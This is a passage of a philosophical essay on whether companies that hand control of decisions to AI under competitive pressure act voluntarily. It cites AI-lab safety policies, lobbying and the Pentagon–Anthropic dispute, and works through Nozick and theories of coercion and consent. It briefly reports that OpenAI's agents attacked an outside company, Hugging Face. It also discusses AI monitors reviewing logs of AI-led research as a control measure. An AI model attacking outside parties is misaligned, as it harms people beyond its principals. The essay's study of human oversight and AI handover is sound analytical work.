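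The Trump administration nevertheless took up part of the plan. On 29 September six AI companies signed an accord with the president on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". These terms fall well short of the slowdown that the July signatories had requested.

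By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily. That month Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. A laboratory would promise not to cross each limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. He welcomed shared measures but pointed out drawbacks in using loss as a limit, including that it does not measure what models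 learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches them to solve problems and write code.

These proposals come closer to a joint refusal of handover than the July statement did. Kaplan writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which concerns who should be in charge of AI research as well as how fast it should go. But the rivals have no way yet to hold one another to it. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who signed the July statement, wants people to keep control with the help of AI monitors. Mowshowitz notes that even Barak's plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

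Amodei would prefer a slower race, but he still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because its benefits are so large. He would apparently decline a joint halt but accept a joint speed limit on AI that improves itself. Whether he is an example of someone forced into the race therefore depends on which of these alternatives is meant.

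### A promise that depends on competitors

Anthropic wrote a similar preference into its own rules in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The revision dropped that pledge. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan telling Time that it had not made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

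Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If one paused to install safeguards while others went ahead without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company calls this a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but the result is bad for everyone. It therefore separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if others don't.

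An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, still listed in the July 2026 version, sets out when the company would delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will match their standard and delay if necessary. But if one careless competitor is three months behind, neither promise applies, and Anthropic may go ahead.

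A company moved by fear of its rivals would make a promise like this, because it would gladly hold back as long as they did. A company tempted by the prize would not want to keep it, since its best chance of winning would come when everyone else was being careful. The appendix is therefore some evidence that Anthropic is moved by fear of its rivals. But Anthropic judges for itself whether the conditions hold, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. A promise that hardly ever takes effect restricts a company very little, so a tempted company could make it to help its reputation.

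Competitors were also only part of the explanation. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests of dangerous abilities were too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards would be very hard for one company to achieve. Some of those safeguards might be impossible for one company even without competitors. The company cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable states is not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

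The policy is about safeguards against catastrophe, which a company can weaken without giving AI any power to decide. The part closest to handing over control is a threshold for AI that can do, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. Once AI reaches that threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble. That might keep people in control of a laboratory where AI does most of the research, but they would be relying on one AI's account of what another has done.

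### Companies that buy AI

Far more companies buy AI than build it. In a 2025 IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives around the world, 64 per cent said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood their value. They also reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return.

The first answer is direct evidence of pressure, and the second suggests that profit alone does not explain the spending. But an executive who buys a chatbot because she fears her competitors has not thereby given it control of the company. IBM also sells AI, so it benefits when executives believe that everyone else is buying. And people who invest for fear of missing out may still be glad that the technology exists.

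The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han has a similar gap. Its players took more risks after their rivals did, but this does not show whether a player would have paid anything for both of them to play safely. Testing that would require offering players that joint option at a price.

### What students would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues studied TikTok and Instagram use among more than a thousand American college students. Economists usually measure an app's value to someone by asking how much she would have to be paid to give it up. This method assumes that everyone else keeps using the app. If her friends stay on it, leaving may cut her off from them, so she may demand a high price to give up an app she wishes did not exist.

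The researchers therefore asked how much a student would need to be paid to deactivate her account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They then asked the same question on the assumption that the others were also being paid to deactivate. Finally, they asked whether she would like the accounts of students at her university, including her own, to be deactivated together, and how much she would pay for this or need to be paid to accept it. Some choices could actually be carried out, so the students had a reason to answer honestly. The averages were as follows.

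| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment a user needed to leave alone | $59 | $47 |
| What a user would pay for everyone to leave, herself included | $28 | $10 |
| What a non-user would pay for the users to leave | $67 | $39 |

The second row indicates that the apps were making students worse off, although the first row alone would suggest the opposite. On average, users would pay to be rid of a product that they would not give up alone for less than about fifty dollars. The researchers estimate that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed, a situation they call a product market trap.

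The difference in price has to come from what the other students do, because a student's own account is inactive for the same four weeks whether she leaves alone or with everyone else. If she simply wanted help breaking a bad habit, her price for leaving alone would be lower too. Students who had stayed off the apps would also pay to have the others leave (last row), which suggests that refusing had not protected them from the harm.

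Of the evidence here, this study comes closest to separating pressure from preference, but it is not about AI. It also does not involve the kind of control that matters for a handover, because a student who gives up time and attention to Instagram can still delete the app.

The design could be adapted to companies that are deciding whether to hand over control. Researchers would first need to define the control precisely. At Alder, for example, the offer might be that for one year a named person sets the prices, can explain them, and can overrule the AI. They would then ask Alder's board how much it would need to be paid to accept this if Birch left its prices to AI, and how much if Birch was certain to keep people in charge. They would also ask how much it would need for both companies to keep people in charge, when both would otherwise use AI. With the payoffs from the games of temptation,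 fear and real preference, counted in millions of dollars, the honest answers are these:

| Payment Alder would need to keep control | Temptation | Fear | Real preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| If Birch hands over | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| If Birch keeps control | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| If both keep control instead of both handing over | −1 | −3 | 1 |

Each answer is the difference between two of Alder's payoffs, and a negative number means that Alder would pay. In the fear game, Alder gets 1 if both companies hand over control and 4 if both keep it, so it would pay up to 3 for both to keep it. The answers in the top row are positive whatever the motive, so researchers can't infer a company's motive from its reluctance to refuse alone. The bottom row separates companies that want to refuse together from those that really want AI, and the middle row separates fear from temptation. The researchers would have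 to ask before the companies had adapted to AI, because afterwards going back might cost the companies more than a joint refusal was worth to them.

No experimenter could afford to compensate a leading AI laboratory for a year of human-led research. Rivals who agreed on how to set prices might also break competition law, and a board might reject the joint offer only because it doubted that its rivals would comply. Researchers could start by asking students in a course how much they would need to be paid to write their essays without AI while their classmates used it, and then how much they would pay for a rule that bound the whole class. That would test Aguirre's claim that students delegate their assignments because their classmates do. For the laboratories, the nearest equivalent of the joint offer is a law with binding limits. A company that spends money and influence to pass a limit on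 itself and its competitors gives better evidence of its preference than one that signs a statement.

### Rivals as an excuse

A company that wanted to go ahead anyway would also say that its rivals forced it to. The claim makes a profitable decision look regrettable, and every company in the race can say the same of the others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but he denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, was preparing to sell shares to the public, and had just had two consecutive profitable quarters. He concludes that the industry should not be left to regulate itself.

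The objection is strongest against the leading company. A company in third place that slows down may lose customers and investors, but the leader can often slow to the speed of the next company without falling behind it. Anthropic concedes this by promising to delay when it has a clear lead, although a slight lead would not trigger the promise.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes, at second hand, Anthropic's remark that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. This may well be true, but it is only a reason to think that pausing would be useless, and a laboratory is forced to continue only if pausing would ruin it. A laboratory that dropped to second place would lose influence and perhaps a great deal of money, but it might still be one of the richest companies in the world.

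Some evidence suggests that companies lose less by refusing to cede control than they fear. Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, which mainly guard against the misuse of AI to make chemical and biological weapons, without waiting for anyone else and at what it calls reasonable cost. Within months of Anthropic's first scaling policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for the sake of its mission, yet the company was ahead in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it expected that one careful developer would stand still while the others raced on, a situation it acknowledged "has not yet arisen".

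Forecasts of this kind are easy to get wrong because companies see how busy their rivals are before they see what those rivals have achieved. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but releases of finished software by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. If Alder's directors heard how much code Birch's programmers were producing, they might think they were hopelessly behind when the difference in products was modest.

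A 30 per cent advantage is still considerable, and it could ruin a competitor if it lasted for years. The finding also concerns ordinary software. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic, whose work may suit AI unusually well, has gained more from delegation. So companies probably differ widely in what they would lose by keeping people in charge, and a board cannot work out its own loss from a single figure for "AI productivity".

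The laboratories' account may still be true. A person can profit from a choice and still have had no acceptable alternative, and an executive who repeats a convenient explanation may believe it. Published evidence supports the claims that at least one leading laboratory delegates to AI and faces competitive pressure, and that many AI builders want to slow down together. No published case yet shows an organisation that gave AI the final say over its aims because its rivals had, and that was willing to give something up so that it and its rivals would all take control back. Even such a case would not settle whether the organisation acted voluntarily, because that depends partly on whether a choice can be involuntary when nobody has wronged the person making it.

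## The view that only a wrongdoer can make a choice involuntary

A company that hands over control because its rivals have done so often has no good alternative. On Robert Nozick's rights account, whether it still acts voluntarily depends on who took the alternatives away and whether they had a right to. Nozick gave this account in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) to defend free markets against the complaint that people do not really agree to a job if they would starve without it. This account is the strongest basis for saying that a handover under competitive pressure is voluntary.

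### The last two people to marry

Nozick holds that when nature narrows someone's options, her choice among the rest is voluntary. For example, someone who wishes she could fly to the shops without a plane still walks there voluntarily. But when other people narrow her options, her choice is involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did.

Nozick imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry. Everyone ranks the members of the other sex in the same order, from A down to Z and from A′ down to Z′. A and A′ marry. B would have preferred A′, and B′ would have preferred A, but they settle for each other, and so on down the alphabet. Z and Z′ can then marry each other or stay single. Each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five, but thinks staying single would be much worse. Nozick says they still marry voluntarily, because the people who left them with this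 choice were entitled to marry whom they liked. He says the same of a worker who must take a job or starve, provided that everyone whose choices shaped the worker's options acted voluntarily and within their rights.

This view has much in its favor. Nearly every choice depends on what other people have already chosen, and hardly anyone gets the option she would like best. If that made a choice involuntary, B and B′ would be unwilling spouses too, and so would most married people. The view also makes clear who can complain about whom. Z cannot accuse Y of forcing him into marriage, since all Y did was marry someone else. Even critics of the AI companies might like the view, because if competition does not make a handover involuntary, a company cannot excuse its own handover by saying that its rivals made the decision for it.

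Nozick's rule needs some changes before it applies to a race. He decides whether Z chose voluntarily by asking the same question about the people ahead of him, back to A, who had nobody ahead of her. Neither of the two shipping companies, Alder and Birch, is in A's position, since each hands over control because it expects the other to. If a company acts voluntarily exactly when its rival acts voluntarily and within its rights, we can consistently say either that both act voluntarily or that neither does. A defender of Nozick can choose between these answers by insisting that involuntariness must start with somebody's wrongful act. Two companies that frighten each other into handing over control would then both act voluntarily, as long as nobody has done wrong.

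### Pressure without a purpose

The economist Friedrich Hayek reached a similar conclusion without resting it entirely on rights. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he described coercion as one person making another serve his purposes by threatening harm, so that obeying becomes the least painful option. A woman who takes a dreadful job to feed her family is under great pressure, but she is not coerced if the people who caused her difficulties were not trying to make her do anything in particular. For Hayek, this kind of market pressure affects her freedom no more than a flood would.

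Hayek did not generally count driving a hard bargain as coercion, but he made an exception for the owner of the only spring in a desert. If people settle at an oasis expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, and every other spring then dries up, the remaining owner can make them do whatever he wants. Hayek (1981), replying to his critic Ronald Hamowy in *Freedom and Coercion*, explained that an offer normally adds to a person's options, however high the price, whereas coercion leaves her worse off than if the coercer had done nothing. But people in the desert are entitled to count on getting water, just as patients are entitled to count on the only doctor who can perform an urgent operation. Someone who refuses to help except on extraordinary terms therefore harms them.

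Some libertarians reject the exception. An essay published by the Mises Institute notes that Hayek saw no coercion when a famous artist refused to paint someone's portrait for less than an enormous fee, and argues that he was wrong to treat the spring differently. Hayek would have to answer that people have a claim to water in an emergency but not to a portrait. His account, which seemed able to do without rights, would then depend on them.

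Hayek's exception for the owner of a spring does not apply to Birch, which offers customers a cheaper service and demands nothing from Alder. The exception would fit a supplier of AI better. If only one laboratory sold a system good enough to keep a shipping company in business, and it sold that system only to companies that let it set their prices, Hayek would have reason to call this coercion. He would not have that reason if several laboratories sold such systems on different terms.

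Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) argues that a proposal coerces only if it meets two tests. It must leave the person who receives it with no reasonable choice but to accept, and it must be wrongful, in that it makes her worse off than she has a right to be in her dealings with the person making it. A gunman who demands a wallet meets both tests. A mechanic who offers a stranded driver a tow at the normal price may leave him no reasonable alternative, but does not wrong him. If Alder faces bankruptcy, it too may have no reasonable alternative, but Birch has not made it a proposal.

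### The argument about AI

Applied to a company that hands over control because its rivals have, the rights account gives this argument:

1. Competition makes a handover involuntary only if some of the people who narrowed the company's options had no right to do what they did.
2. The people who narrowed its options were its rivals, who handed their own companies to AI and then competed for customers.
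3. The rivals had a right to do both of these things.
4. Therefore, competition did not make the handover involuntary.

The conclusion follows from the premises. It applies to each company separately, so it does not settle whether many voluntary handovers would amount to a decision by humanity. It is also consistent with a company having hated handing over control.

Nozick would defend the third premise by denying that people have a general right to a say in whatever affects them. The conductor Arturo Toscanini led an orchestra that depended on him for its income. If he had retired, most of the musicians would probably have had to take worse jobs, but Nozick doesn't think this entitled them to vote on his retirement. Alder depends on what Birch does in much the same way, and has no more right to a vote on how Birch runs its ships.

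### A contract to keep control

Nozick also discusses people who would do something if everybody else did it, but not otherwise. He imagines rich people who favour a compulsory scheme for helping the poor but would not give alone. One of their reasons is that a person who gave while others kept their money might be "in a worse competitive position". Nozick replies that if they all prefer to give on condition that the others give, they can sign a contract to give on that condition.

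Alder and Birch could do the same. A contract would provide the trust they lack in the fear game and, if a court enforced it, the punishment for cheating they lack in the temptation game. Even the small state that Nozick favoured enforces contracts. He could therefore say that companies that regret a joint handover should have signed a contract not to hand over control.

Nozick's answer works less well for companies than for charity. A gift helps its recipient even if some rich people refuse to join in, so he can tell the givers to ignore a few refusers. But shipping companies cannot ignore a competitor that stays out of the contract, lets AI run its fleet and takes their customers. A single large company that really prefers AI could make the agreement useless to everyone else.

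Competition law may also forbid the contract, and Nozick would have had little sympathy for such a law. Bader recalls in *Liberty and justice* that Nozick objected to states that forbid "capitalist acts between consenting adults". If companies would have signed a joint refusal, and the state had no right to stop them but did, then it wrongfully helped to narrow their options. The second premise would be false, because rivals would not be the only people who had narrowed the options, and a libertarian would have to take seriously the possibility that the handover was involuntary.

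So far this is only a possibility. Altman's remark that OpenAI could deal with safety without an antitrust exemption suggests that the law leaves companies some room to address it. A contract between American laboratories would also not bind Chinese ones. Anyone who thinks states are entitled to ban cartels will not consider the ban a wrong, even if it prevents a useful agreement.

### The prisoner who is not forced to stay

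G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher and longtime critic of Nozick, thought that the first premise rested on an absurd idea. If a court justly sends a burglar to prison, the judge, the police and the guards all act within their rights, so on Nozick's account nobody forces the burglar to stay in his cell, even though the door is locked. Some defenders of free markets also find the objection convincing. *Against Moralized Freedom*, published on a libertarian website, argues that anyone who defines freedom by rights must call this man free even while armed guards watch him.

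One reply is that Nozick's account is about people who choose from a narrowed range of options, and the burglar behind a locked door has no choice to make. But some prisons have no locked doors. Their inmates stay because the police would catch them if they left, and a judge would add a year or two to their sentences. These inmates do choose to stay, and the people who deter them from leaving have every right to do so, which means Nozick would have to say that the inmates stay voluntarily.

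In *Zwolinski Tries to Take Rothbard to the Mat*, David Gordon answers the objection on behalf of Murray Rothbard, an economist who held that only an infringement of property rights restricts freedom. Gordon argues that this definition applies to people who respect one another's rights, and that punishment needs a separate theory. On his account, a just court rightly deprives a burglar of his freedom. This is a sensible description of prison, but Gordon thereby concedes that one person can take away another's freedom without wronging him. If a judge can do this, we need a reason to think a competitor cannot.

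Bader offers a more exact reply. He says a person who has a right to do something is free to do it if nobody is violating his rights by preventing him, and unfree to do it if somebody is. A person who has no right to do it is "not-free" to do it. The burglar has no right to walk out, so he is not-free to leave, and the account does not have to call him free. Bader also tries to answer the prisoner objection in a section of his chapter *Moralizing Liberty*.

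This removes the worst of the absurdity, but it helps less with Alder. Unlike the burglar, Alder has every right to do what it wants, which is to keep people in charge. If Birch's competition makes this impossible but doesn't violate Alder's rights, then under Bader's scheme Alder is free to keep control but unable to. The directors might accept this description and still deny that they handed over control of their own will, because whether they were free to keep it is a separate question from why they gave it up.

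Bader also concedes that if we need to know what people's rights are before we can say whether they are free, we cannot use their freedom to prove what their rights are. The same is true of voluntariness on Nozick's account. Calling a handover voluntary means only that anyone who narrowed the options had the right to do so, so its voluntariness is not an additional reason to think it legitimate. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti concludes that rights do not belong in the definition of voluntariness. On her alternatives account, a choice is involuntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative, whether or not anyone has wronged her. Anyone who keeps rights in the definition must show that the rivals acted within theirs in order to call the handover voluntary.

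### Risks that strangers have not accepted

This is easier to believe of shipping companies than of AI laboratories. If Birch lets AI set its freight rates and the rates are bad, its owners lose money, but if a laboratory lets AI direct its research and then loses control of the result, strangers may be hurt. OpenAI's agents have already attacked one outside company, Hugging Face.

People have a right not to be harmed, and plausibly a right not to be put in serious danger. Suppose a laboratory gets ahead by cutting short its safety tests, and the resulting danger to the public violates people's rights. If a competitor then hands its own research to AI to keep up, it does so because of something the first laboratory had no right to do. Even Nozick might therefore have to call the competitor's choice involuntary.

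This argument succeeds only if the danger is large enough to violate somebody's rights. Nozick asked how small a chance of harm would still be a violation, and he found the question hard. Suppose that by skipping a test, a laboratory adds a one-in-a-million chance that everyone on earth will die. For each person, that is roughly the risk of driving a few hundred kilometres, but in a population of eight billion, the expected number of deaths is 8,000. A theory that considers people one at a time may permit the laboratory to skip the test, while a theory that adds up the risk to everyone will probably forbid it. Many people in the industry think the real risk is far higher, and if they are right, both theories would forbid skipping it.

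The people put at risk must also not have accepted the risk. Pedestrians run a small risk from motorists, but most also travel by car, buy goods delivered by lorry and can vote on traffic laws. A laboratory might say that the public will likewise benefit from the medicines its AI discovers, but people can expect to benefit from a risk without accepting it. A surgeon may not operate on a sleeping stranger just because the operation would do him good. No voters have had a direct say in how much danger of this kind laboratories may create.

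The argument works only if the first laboratory's recklessness is what puts pressure on its rival. If the laboratory would have been just as far ahead after doing every test, its rival would have faced the same choice anyway. The argument is therefore stronger where safety work slows a laboratory down than where the advantage comes from better researchers or more computers.

A further difficulty is that the laboratory may have wronged the public rather than its rival. Suppose there are two dye works beside a river, and one starts dumping its waste into the water. This poisons a village downstream and saves the company enough money to cut its prices, so the other must do the same or close. Nozick asks only whether other people "had the right to act as they did", and the first dye works did not, so the second pollutes involuntarily. Wertheimer would ask whether the first dye works had wronged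 the second, and the obvious victims are the villagers. Racing endangers the public in much the same way. If only a wrong to the rival counts, the argument fails unless the rival can show that it had a right of its own not to face competitors who endanger people.

Nozick's wording favours the argument, but his supporting idea, that a person needs someone to complain about, fits Wertheimer's test better. Either way, the claim that humanity could choose a peaceful handover gains little. If the risk argument works, laboratories arrive at the handover by violating people's rights. If it fails, then on the rights account each laboratory hands over control voluntarily and has to answer for doing so. Even if the second dye works acted involuntarily, the villagers would still want it to stop.

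### Whether competition has coercers

Hayek and Wertheimer look for someone who makes a demand, but some critics of capitalism think people can be forced without anyone making one. Jeffrey Reiman argued in 1987 that the way a society arranges ownership can itself force people to do things. Workers who own no factories have to work for people who do. Each worker may have several employers to choose from, none of whom forces her to work for him, but the arrangement forces workers as a group to work for somebody. Reiman distinguishes the arrangement from a natural force such as a flood because people keep it in place, for example by enforcing property rights, and could change it.

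Søren Mau's *Mute Compulsion* (2023) describes how capital exercises power without violence or persuasion, by controlling the things people need to live. Owners are subject to this power too, since a company that ignores the market will eventually fail. Something similar happens in an AI race. By handing control to AI, Alder and Birch each help compel the other to do the same.

Waheed Hussain made a related complaint about markets without naming a coercer. In *Freedom and the Invisible Hand*, Franklin-Hall (2025) explains Hussain's view that markets coordinate production well but draw people into patterns of activity that bypass their own judgement, which makes the market potentially "authoritarian". Alder's directors might recognise this. They may have thought hard about whether people should run shipping companies, only to find that freight prices determined the outcome regardless of their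 judgement.

The usual reply is that without a threat or an intention, competitive pressure is coercion only in a metaphorical sense. If narrowing someone's options were enough, ordinary life would be full of coercion. Nozick describes a woman who receives marriage proposals from four men. Her decision will change all their lives and disappoint at least three of them, but nobody would say that she coerces those three into marrying somebody else.

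Alder and Birch's payoffs strengthen the reply. Suppose that Birch has already handed control to AI. In the fear game, Birch gets 3 if Alder keeps people in charge and 1 if Alder copies it. The payoffs are 4 and 1 in the temptation game, and 4 and 3 even where both companies really prefer AI. Birch is therefore always better off if Alder refuses. This makes Birch nearly the opposite of a mugger, who wants his victim to hand over the wallet, because Birch puts pressure on Alder to hand over control but would much rather Alder refused.

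According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work focused on coercion since a 1969 essay by Nozick has explained it by how a demand changes the victim's situation. Philosophers who look only at the person under pressure can miss the difference between a rival and a mugger, because both leave someone with a choice between two bad options.

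The objection is right about the word "coercion", at least in a race where nobody makes demands. But it doesn't refute what Reiman and Mau say about compulsion, because an arrangement can compel people even if nobody designed it to. Nor does it refute Reiman's point that people maintain the arrangement, which gives us something to investigate.

David Zimmerman's "Coercive Wage Offers" (1981) describes a factory owner who kidnaps a man, leaves him on the island where the factory stands, and the next day offers him a job on miserable terms. The job is better than starving on the beach, but Zimmerman still calls the offer coercive, because the owner is actively preventing the man from being in a situation he would much prefer. If another employer on the island, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes the same offer, he may exploit the man but does not coerce him.

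In the AI race, the preferred situation is one in which all the rivals keep people in charge. A company that merely competes resembles the second employer, because it acts within a situation that already exists, while a company that works to prevent any enforceable limit on the race looks more like the kidnapper. Zimmerman's test is about people who make offers, so it would have to be extended to cover a rival that makes none, but it is at least a reason to examine what particular companies have done.

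### Who keeps the race going

In March 2025 OpenAI cited competition from China when it asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. That June the *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from a budget bill. In August investors and executives announced Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who opposed strict AI rules. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund's first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored an AI safety bill in New York.

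In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. That October, however, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already in Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, although Anthropic said this wording was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

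Lobbying weakens a company's claim that it has no choice only if the company opposed a limit that would have bound the rivals it feared. Most of the state laws at issue did not regulate how much control companies could give to AI. California's 2025 law, for example, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A company could oppose fifty different sets of rules and still welcome one national or international limit. It could also fear that an American law would hold it back while its Chinese competitors continued. In July 2026, sixteen months after asking for relief from state laws, OpenAI endorsed the request for a way to pace frontier AI development.

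Even so, someone who pays to defeat rules has less right to describe the race as something no one controls. State laws are one of the few ways American companies could begin to bind one another, and a ban on them would have removed that option for ten years, whatever the companies later came to want. Zimmerman would have reason to ask whether the ban's backers were keeping more cautious companies out of a situation those companies would have preferred.

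On Nozick's account, by contrast, a company that loses the argument over a bill still hands over control voluntarily, because companies and citizens have a right to petition their legislators, and legislators have a right to vote against the bill. Some people will find this reassuring, because political defeats are normal in a democracy. Others will think it strange that a company could spend a fortune to prevent every joint refusal, and its rivals would still count as handing over control voluntarily because the spending was legal.

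### A demand from the Pentagon

In a 2026 dispute, the pressure on an AI company came from an identifiable party, the US government. Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. The dispute over autonomous weapons is closely related to handing control to AI, since these weapons let machines make decisions about killing that soldiers would otherwise make.

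Hayek could find in this case the intention that he finds lacking in a market. If the Pentagon used the designation to make Anthropic drop its conditions, it was trying to make the company serve the Pentagon's purposes by threatening to harm it, whereas Birch never asked Alder for anything.

For Nozick and Wertheimer, the answer depends on whether the government acted within its rights, and courts have disagreed about that. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic asked the full court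 to rehear the case in October.

Judges rule on legal rights, and Nozick was concerned with moral rights that exist before any law, but the dispute still shows how his account would work. The Pentagon, like any customer, is entitled to stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes, much as Hayek's artist is entitled to turn down a portrait. A designation that punishes a company for what it says is harder to defend. If Anthropic had given in, Nozick would have needed to know whether the Pentagon was acting as a customer or punishing speech before he could say whether the company gave in voluntarily, even though the pressure on it would have been the same either way.

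Anthropic kept its conditions, accepted the designation and went to court, so it evidently had an alternative it could bear. Earlier in the year it had dropped its pledge to pause, partly for fear of competitors who had made no threats or demands. The case in which Anthropic gave way therefore lacked the coercer that this theory requires, while the case in which it held out had a plausible one.

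## Whether consent given under pressure of circumstances is valid

A surgeon tells a woman with a burst appendix that she will probably die without an operation, so she signs the consent form. Her choice is involuntary on Serena Olsaretti's alternatives account, because she makes it for lack of any acceptable alternative. Yet nobody thinks the surgeon assaults her when he operates. Her consent is valid in that it gives him a permission he would otherwise lack.

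Wilkinson (2015), in *Exploitation in International Paid Surrogacy Arrangements*, compares a cancer patient who agrees to treatment with someone whose assailant demands a kidney. Neither has a tolerable alternative to agreeing, but only the assailant's victim gives invalid consent. So even if competitive pressure made Alder, the shipping company, hand over control involuntarily, the recipient may still have a right to that control.

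The patient's consent counts partly because ignoring it would hurt her. If a desperate person could not give permission, the surgeon would have to let her die to respect her. It also matters that he did not make her ill. Suppose he had poisoned her so that she would need him. If no other surgeon were within reach, she would still want him to operate and he still should, but he could not keep his fee. Her agreement can therefore permit the operation without obliging her to pay, even though she agreed to both under the same pressure.

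The patient's permission also covers only one operation, and she can refuse the next when she wakes. Handing control to AI includes handing over the power to revise the arrangement later, so it is more like a patient giving the surgeon authority over her body for life.

### Pressure from someone other than the recipient

In a race, the company that applies the pressure is usually not the one that receives control. Suppose a company called Alder hands its decisions to an AI system built by a laboratory called Cedar. The pressure comes from Alder's competitor, Birch, which would prefer that Alder not sign an agreement with Cedar.

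In *Consent Under Pressure*, Millum (2013) considers pressure that comes from a third party. He accepts the common view that consent given because of natural misfortune is valid, and that consent given because the recipient made a threat is not. He then imagines a man who threatens to beat a woman unless she gives $500 to somebody else. The recipient knows nothing about the threat and puts the cash in his mattress. When the woman escapes and asks for her money, the recipient ought to return it, although he did nothing wrong. Millum explains that consent is valid only if the person with authority over a decision makes it herself. The man who threatened the woman left her only one reasonable option, so he in effect made a decision that was hers to make.

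Some threats leave consent valid. A threat may be too weak to invalidate it, such as "Your money or I mock you!", which a person can reasonably be expected to resist. A threat may also be powerful but legitimate, as when Flora tells her idle boyfriend that she will leave him unless he pays rent. He might prefer a broken nose to losing her, but she may keep the rent he pays because she has a right to leave.

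Even where consent is invalid, Millum thinks the recipient may sometimes act on it. If a thug will beat a woman unless she gets a tattoo, and the tattooist cannot stop him, the tattooist may do as she asks. In another case, she must sell her bicycle to raise $100. She would prefer the buyer to give her the money and let her keep the bicycle, but he may buy it because he needs a bicycle to get to work and cannot afford to give $100 away. Millum's test is whether the two would make this decision together if each took the other's interests as seriously as their own. A buyer who could easily help her in a way she would prefer must not use her trouble to get what he wants.

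Several philosophers think Millum declares too much consent invalid. In *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2024), Enoch discusses a man who hires a bodyguard because somebody is threatening him. The bodyguard surely owns his fee, although the client would never have paid it without the threat. In *Consent and Third-Party Coercion* (2021), Gerver holds that such consent is valid if the recipient has offered every option he has a duty to offer, and none that he has a duty to withhold because it would reduce the other person's autonomy. Bajaj and Tomlin take a middle position in *Consenting under Coercion* (2023). They argue that consent given under severe coercion is at most partly valid, so it weakens the recipient's duties without removing them.

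The recipient's own conduct matters on all of these views. If Birch competes within its rights, its pressure resembles Flora's, and Alder's consent is valid however little choice the directors had. If Birch got ahead by wronging Alder, whether Alder's consent is valid depends on what else Cedar could have offered. If Cedar could, at little cost, run Alder's ships under a contract that the directors can cancel at a month's notice, then on Millum's test it may not use Birch's wrongdoing to demand permanent control. Gerver would reach the same conclusion if Cedar has a duty to offer such a contract, but somebody would have to show that it does.

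### Why duress undermines consent

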